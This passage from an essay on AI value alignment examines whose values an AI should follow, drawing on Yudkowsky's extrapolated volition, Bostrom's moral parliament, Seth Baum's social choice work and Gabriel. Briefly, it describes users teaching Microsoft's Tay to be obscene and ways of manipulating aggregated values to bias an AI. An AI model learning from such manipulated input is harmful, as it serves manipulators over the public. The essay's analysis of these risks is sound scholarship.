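One reader of the Arbital page listed people who might dispute the boundary. Alice wants equal weight for everyone now alive. Carol, who is rich, wants to weight people by their present influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants to include everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to include future generations. The reader thought none of these proposals was obvious enough to end the argument. The reader added that if the aim is to stop people fighting over AI, equal weights are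 an odd choice, because the researchers, investors and regulators best placed to fight would lose most of their influence. This is a shrewd point about keeping the peace, but as a way to decide whose values count, weighting people by their power to fight has the same defect as Gauthier's theory, since people with nothing to offer and no power to cause trouble would get nothing.

Including everybody is also risky. Yudkowsky considers what might happen if only 20 per cent of people turned out to be nice. The other 80 per cent might vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. None of the voters would suffer, and the victims would not exist until after the vote. He admits that his proposal allows this, but he refuses to add a bill of rights because he thinks that would amount to the programmers taking over the world. He would allow an off switch, and perhaps a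 "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and says only yes or no. If the answer is no, the programmers may try another starting point, but he would be suspicious of anyone who needed more than three attempts, because programmers who keep trying until they like the outcome are choosing it themselves.

The later version on Arbital gives this check to the project's contributors. The AI would extrapolate their wishes separately and let them accept or reject what everyone's wishes had produced. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore everybody else if they had unchecked power. If they rejected the second result too, the AI would shut down. The contributors would probably be better judges than the 80 per cent, if they are as nice as they hope, but this gives them a veto in a proposal that originally denied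 its builders a larger vote.

Under some rules for combining people's wishes, even a small group could do great harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a model in which representatives of different moral views bargain as if in a parliament. In his original version, if the bargaining fails, one of them is chosen at random to be dictator. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with seeing the danger in this rule. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and that any other dictator would choose heaven. For the other 99 per cent, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do slightly better to hand the whole future to the 1 per cent in return for a world with neither heaven nor hell, which is worth 0.

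### One car and three choices

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the risk researcher Seth Baum argues that designers of any AI system meant to follow society's values must decide whose values count (standing), how to measure those values, and how to combine them into one set of instructions (aggregation). He applies this to coherent extrapolated volition and to "bottom-up" systems, which learn ethics from the people around them, roughly as children do.

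Designers can't leave these choices to the AI, he says, because the choices determine how the AI would make them. Countries have faced the same difficulty in deciding who can vote. Women in the United States, for example, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Baum's main example is a self-driving car. Driving fast saves its occupants time, but driving more slowly uses less energy and causes less pollution, which is better for almost everyone else. He cites a study in which energy efficiency varied by 13 per cent depending on how engineers programmed the vehicle, which is a large difference across all the world's cars.

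An invented example shows how each choice can change the result. Suppose a town has 100 residents, 45 of whom drive. If the designers of a self-driving car watched what people do, they would see 35 drivers going fast, 10 going slowly, and the 55 residents who don't drive going out of their way to walk on streets with slow traffic. If the designers sent out a questionnaire instead, 30 of the drivers would say that cars ought to go slowly. Suppose also that each preference for fast cars has strength 2 and each preference for slow cars has strength 1.

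| Who has standing | How designers measure values | How they aggregate them | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 45 drivers | Watching | Headcount | Fast, 35 to 10 |
| The 45 drivers | Asking | Headcount | Slow, 30 to 15 |
| All 100 residents | Watching | Headcount | Slow, 65 to 35 |
| All 100 residents | Watching | Summed strength | Fast, 70 to 65 |

The designers could defend any row of the table by saying that the car follows people's values.

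The choice of who has standing matters even more over longer periods. About a quarter of the people alive when Baum wrote were under 15, and future generations could vastly outnumber everyone now living. Those generations will have to live with today's pollution, but designers cannot observe or question them, so someone has to speak for them. If AI systems ever deserve standing, anyone who can make enough copies of one could outvote humanity.

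Measuring people's values is difficult because people contradict themselves. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving would speed, while one that learns from her opinions would not, and one could argue that either had learned her true values. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much less people value future gains than present ones. The annual discount rates ranged from −6 per cent, at which future gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which they count for nothing. Some of this variation came from asking about different things, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to the method of measurement.

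Yudkowsky would avoid some of these contradictions by measuring what people would think after reflection. Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, whose reasoning led him to conclude that it is wrong to have children and that humanity should die out. Baum thinks common sense was better in this case. Many people will agree, but he can make that judgment only because he already has a view about human extinction. A designer who corrected the procedure for the same reason would be relying on her own values, which the procedure was supposed to replace.

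People with absolute convictions make it harder to aggregate preferences. Suppose one resident believes that nobody may ever pollute beyond a certain limit, and another believes that nobody may ever restrict how he drives. If neither would give way in exchange for anything, their preferences seem to have infinite strength in opposite directions. Designers can cap the strength of every preference, but that misrepresents people who think some things should never be traded away.

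Designers can also make these choices unintentionally. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users, and a vocal minority who kept talking to it taught it to be obscene. As Baum points out, a system that learns from every conversation lets people vote as often as they like. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods tend to combine different people's values, often only implicitly. A developer who averages people's ratings of a chatbot's answers has decided who counts and how much, even if nobody at the company discussed it.

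Once people know how an AI adds up their values, some of them will try to change the total. Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) calls this a major challenge that earlier work overlooked. In the invented town, a headcount of all 100 residents favours slow cars by 65 to 35. If a manufacturer got 16 of the walkers to take up fast driving, the count would favour fast cars by 51 to 49. A summary of the paper from Baum's institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, mentions much worse methods, including fertility policy and genocide, which change who is there to be counted. But some attempts to change people's values are good, such as teaching children not to bully, so the institute says that ethics has to distinguish good manipulations from bad ones. Designers therefore need some moral views before they can tell whether the total reflects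 society's values or those of someone who manipulated it.

### Helping people on their own terms

Once designers have settled who counts, they still have to decide what an AI should do for those people. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel considers several answers besides following instructions.

An AI that followed the preferences people reveal by their behaviour would face several problems. Many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and people seldom face emergencies, so their ordinary choices are weak evidence of what they would want in one. People also want things that harm them, and some want to harm others or to control what others do in private. As the economist Amartya Sen noted, people who have had little all their lives may come to accept it. An AI that gave them only what they seemed to want would treat their deprivation as something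 they chose.

Better information would remove some of these mistakes but not the cruelty, since a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Gabriel thinks an AI that served people's objective interests, such as health, security and education, would avoid many of the problems. But blaming an innocent person to prevent violence might still be in a society's interest, as it was with the clerk who locked the village office, and Gabriel thinks an AI shouldn't do this.

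If reasons come only from desires, as Fyfe and Street believe, serving people's interests raises a further difficulty. Suppose a widow wants to spend her savings on repairing a chapel in a country she will never visit again, and would still want this after careful thought and with all the facts. An AI that manages her money pays for physiotherapy instead, because health is good for her. A philosopher who believes in objective interests could say that the AI knows better than she does what is good for her. On the desire-based view, there is no such fact for the AI to know, and it has simply replaced her desires with those of its designers.

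The obvious remedy, giving people whatever they would want on reflection, would let thoughtful sadists harm a victim if there were enough of them and they wanted it badly enough. Designers would also have to decide what counts as having desires. A program that runs a paperclip factory pursues production as steadily as any person pursues a goal, but few people would feel obliged to make paperclips for its sake.

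Most designers would rightly refuse to help the sadists or the factory, but in doing so they would rely on their own view of which desires deserve help. They can rely on it less often by granting all but the worst requests, which would mean giving the widow her chapel and still refusing the sadists. They can't avoid it entirely, because someone has to decide which requests are the worst.

Desirism offers limited guidance here. Fyfe meant it to explain human moral concepts such as negligence and excuse. His claim that desires are the only reasons could apply to machines, but it does not settle any of Baum's three choices. The closest case in Fyfe's work is his example of a planet where Alph chooses an injection for Betty. Developers who train an AI are in a similar position because they decide what it will pursue, but Alph had only his own desires to consider.

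### Principles for people who disagree

Gabriel thinks many disputes in metaethics make little difference to an AI designer. An AI can only follow somebody's beliefs about value, whether or not Mackie was right that there are no objective values. Even if he was right, it could be prudent to follow a community's moral beliefs, because they help its members cooperate and usually exclude malicious aims.

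That leaves a wide choice of principles. An AI could promote everyone's interests while giving priority to the worst off. It could try to be compassionate, generous and wise. Or it could protect relationships between people, as in the southern African philosophy of *ubuntu*, according to which a person is a person through other people. Gabriel asks who has the right to choose among these, and argues that the designer's task is to find a way of selecting principles that suits a world in which people hold different and reasonable beliefs about value, rather than to find the true moral theory and install it.

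Smith's two philosophers help to show why this is attractive. If Shinger, the utilitarian, built an AI that maximises happiness, Shcanlon would have to live under a powerful system whose justification he doesn't accept. Shinger would be in the same position if Shcanlon built it. They could instead look for rules that both could accept, without either having to convert the other. They might agree that the system shouldn't deceive its users, Shinger because deception causes unhappiness and Shcanlon because it wrongs the person deceived.

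The proposal depends heavily on what "reasonable" means. A planter who thinks that some people are natural slaves also has beliefs about value, and nobody wants principles that he could accept. Excluding him requires a standard of reasonableness, and whoever sets that standard decides who "we" are. Principles that everyone accepts may also be too vague to settle much. The peoples in Curry's study approved of respecting property, but they disagreed about what a person could own and whether that included other people.

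Some developers already work from written principles. *Justice After Identity* describes one such method, Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022. The developers have a model criticise and revise its own answers according to an explicit list of principles, instead of relying on people to label answers case by case. One clear advantage over learning from behaviour is that outsiders can read the list and object to it if the developers publish it. But *Justice After Identity* raises the question of which principles the list should include.

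The paper's suggestion comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people should adjust their judgements about cases, their general principles and their background theories until they all fit together. Language models could help people do this by comparing principles, producing counterexamples and restating a conflict from several points of view. The paper adds that fluent writing does not prove that a model is morally reliable, and that a model may make moral views seem less varied than they are. For instance, if developers trained a model mostly on text from the port, its account of why the villagers keep wrecked cargo might be grammatical and polite but unlike anything a villager would say.

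A written list can also blur the difference between the people who may give an AI orders and the people whose interests it should consider. Suppose a company ranks its own rules above those of the businesses that use its chatbot, and theirs above the requests of individual users. A landlady asks the chatbot for a letter that will frighten her tenant into leaving before his lease ends. The ranking determines whether the chatbot should obey her or the business that runs the service, but it doesn't cover the interests of the tenant, who has given no instructions and may not know that the chatbot exists. He needs someone else to write a rule that protects people outside the conversation.

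### If there is no neutral "we"

These problems support an objection to any attempt to define "we", since every proposed group leaves somebody out, every way of combining people's values favours somebody, and anyone choosing between the groups belongs to at least one of them. Yudkowsky concedes this when he writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Perhaps designers should instead look for a fair procedure, let users choose, or build several systems with different values.

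The case for a fair procedure is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Baum thinks this gives designers little guidance, because they have to choose who has standing before anybody can have a say. He also rejects the idea that a large group can be trusted simply because it is wiser than a few designers. Showing that the group's answers were better would require a standard of "better" that didn't come from the group.

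Baum's criticism is correct but somewhat too severe. He grants that consulting society can reduce how much designers impose their own views, and this reduction is worthwhile. Designers can't choose whose values count in a fully neutral way, but they can limit their own influence by publishing their three choices, inviting objections from people they left out and making the choices easy to reverse. They don't need a perfect definition of "we" to do this. However, people who are never told about the procedure, or aren't born yet, will still depend on others to object for them.

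Letting users choose works well when the result affects only the user. If one person wants blunt criticism of her poems and another wants gentle encouragement, a chatbot can give each of them what they want without anyone having to work out which preference humanity would favor. Letting the occupants choose works badly in the case of the car, because it takes only their values into account.

Christian Rovner, a reader whose questions Yudkowsky printed with his essay, wanted individuals to have much more choice. He was uncomfortable with letting an extrapolated majority coerce anyone, and said that libertarianism is about not imposing one's will on others. Yudkowsky answered that building libertarianism into the AI would impose it on humankind. He preferred to start with a collective decision because people could use it to give everyone individual control later, whereas people who started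 with individual control could never return to collective decisions. This is a good reason for caution, but a collective decision may be no easier to reverse, since a majority that controlled a superintelligence could vote to keep its power forever. Yudkowsky admitted that if the libertarians are right, he was wrong to allow any coercion.

A third possibility is to have several systems, so that the port and the fishing village could each use one that follows its own moral outlook. A mistake in one system would then do less damage than if everyone had to use the same one, and people could compare the results. But the two systems would give opposite advice about the same crate on the beach. The clerk who belongs to both communities would have to choose between the systems, and an orphan in the village would get one that reflected the values of the people who neglect her.

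Designers can combine these approaches. Gabriel mentions Mill's harm principle, on which people may do as they like unless they harm someone else, as a way of letting users direct an AI within fixed limits. The definition of "we" hardly matters for most requests, which would fall well inside the limits, but it matters a great deal when deciding where to set them. For example, a manufacturer can let a car's occupants choose how fast it drives, but a man with asthma who lives beside the road has no control over their choice and has a reason to want a say in the maximum speed.
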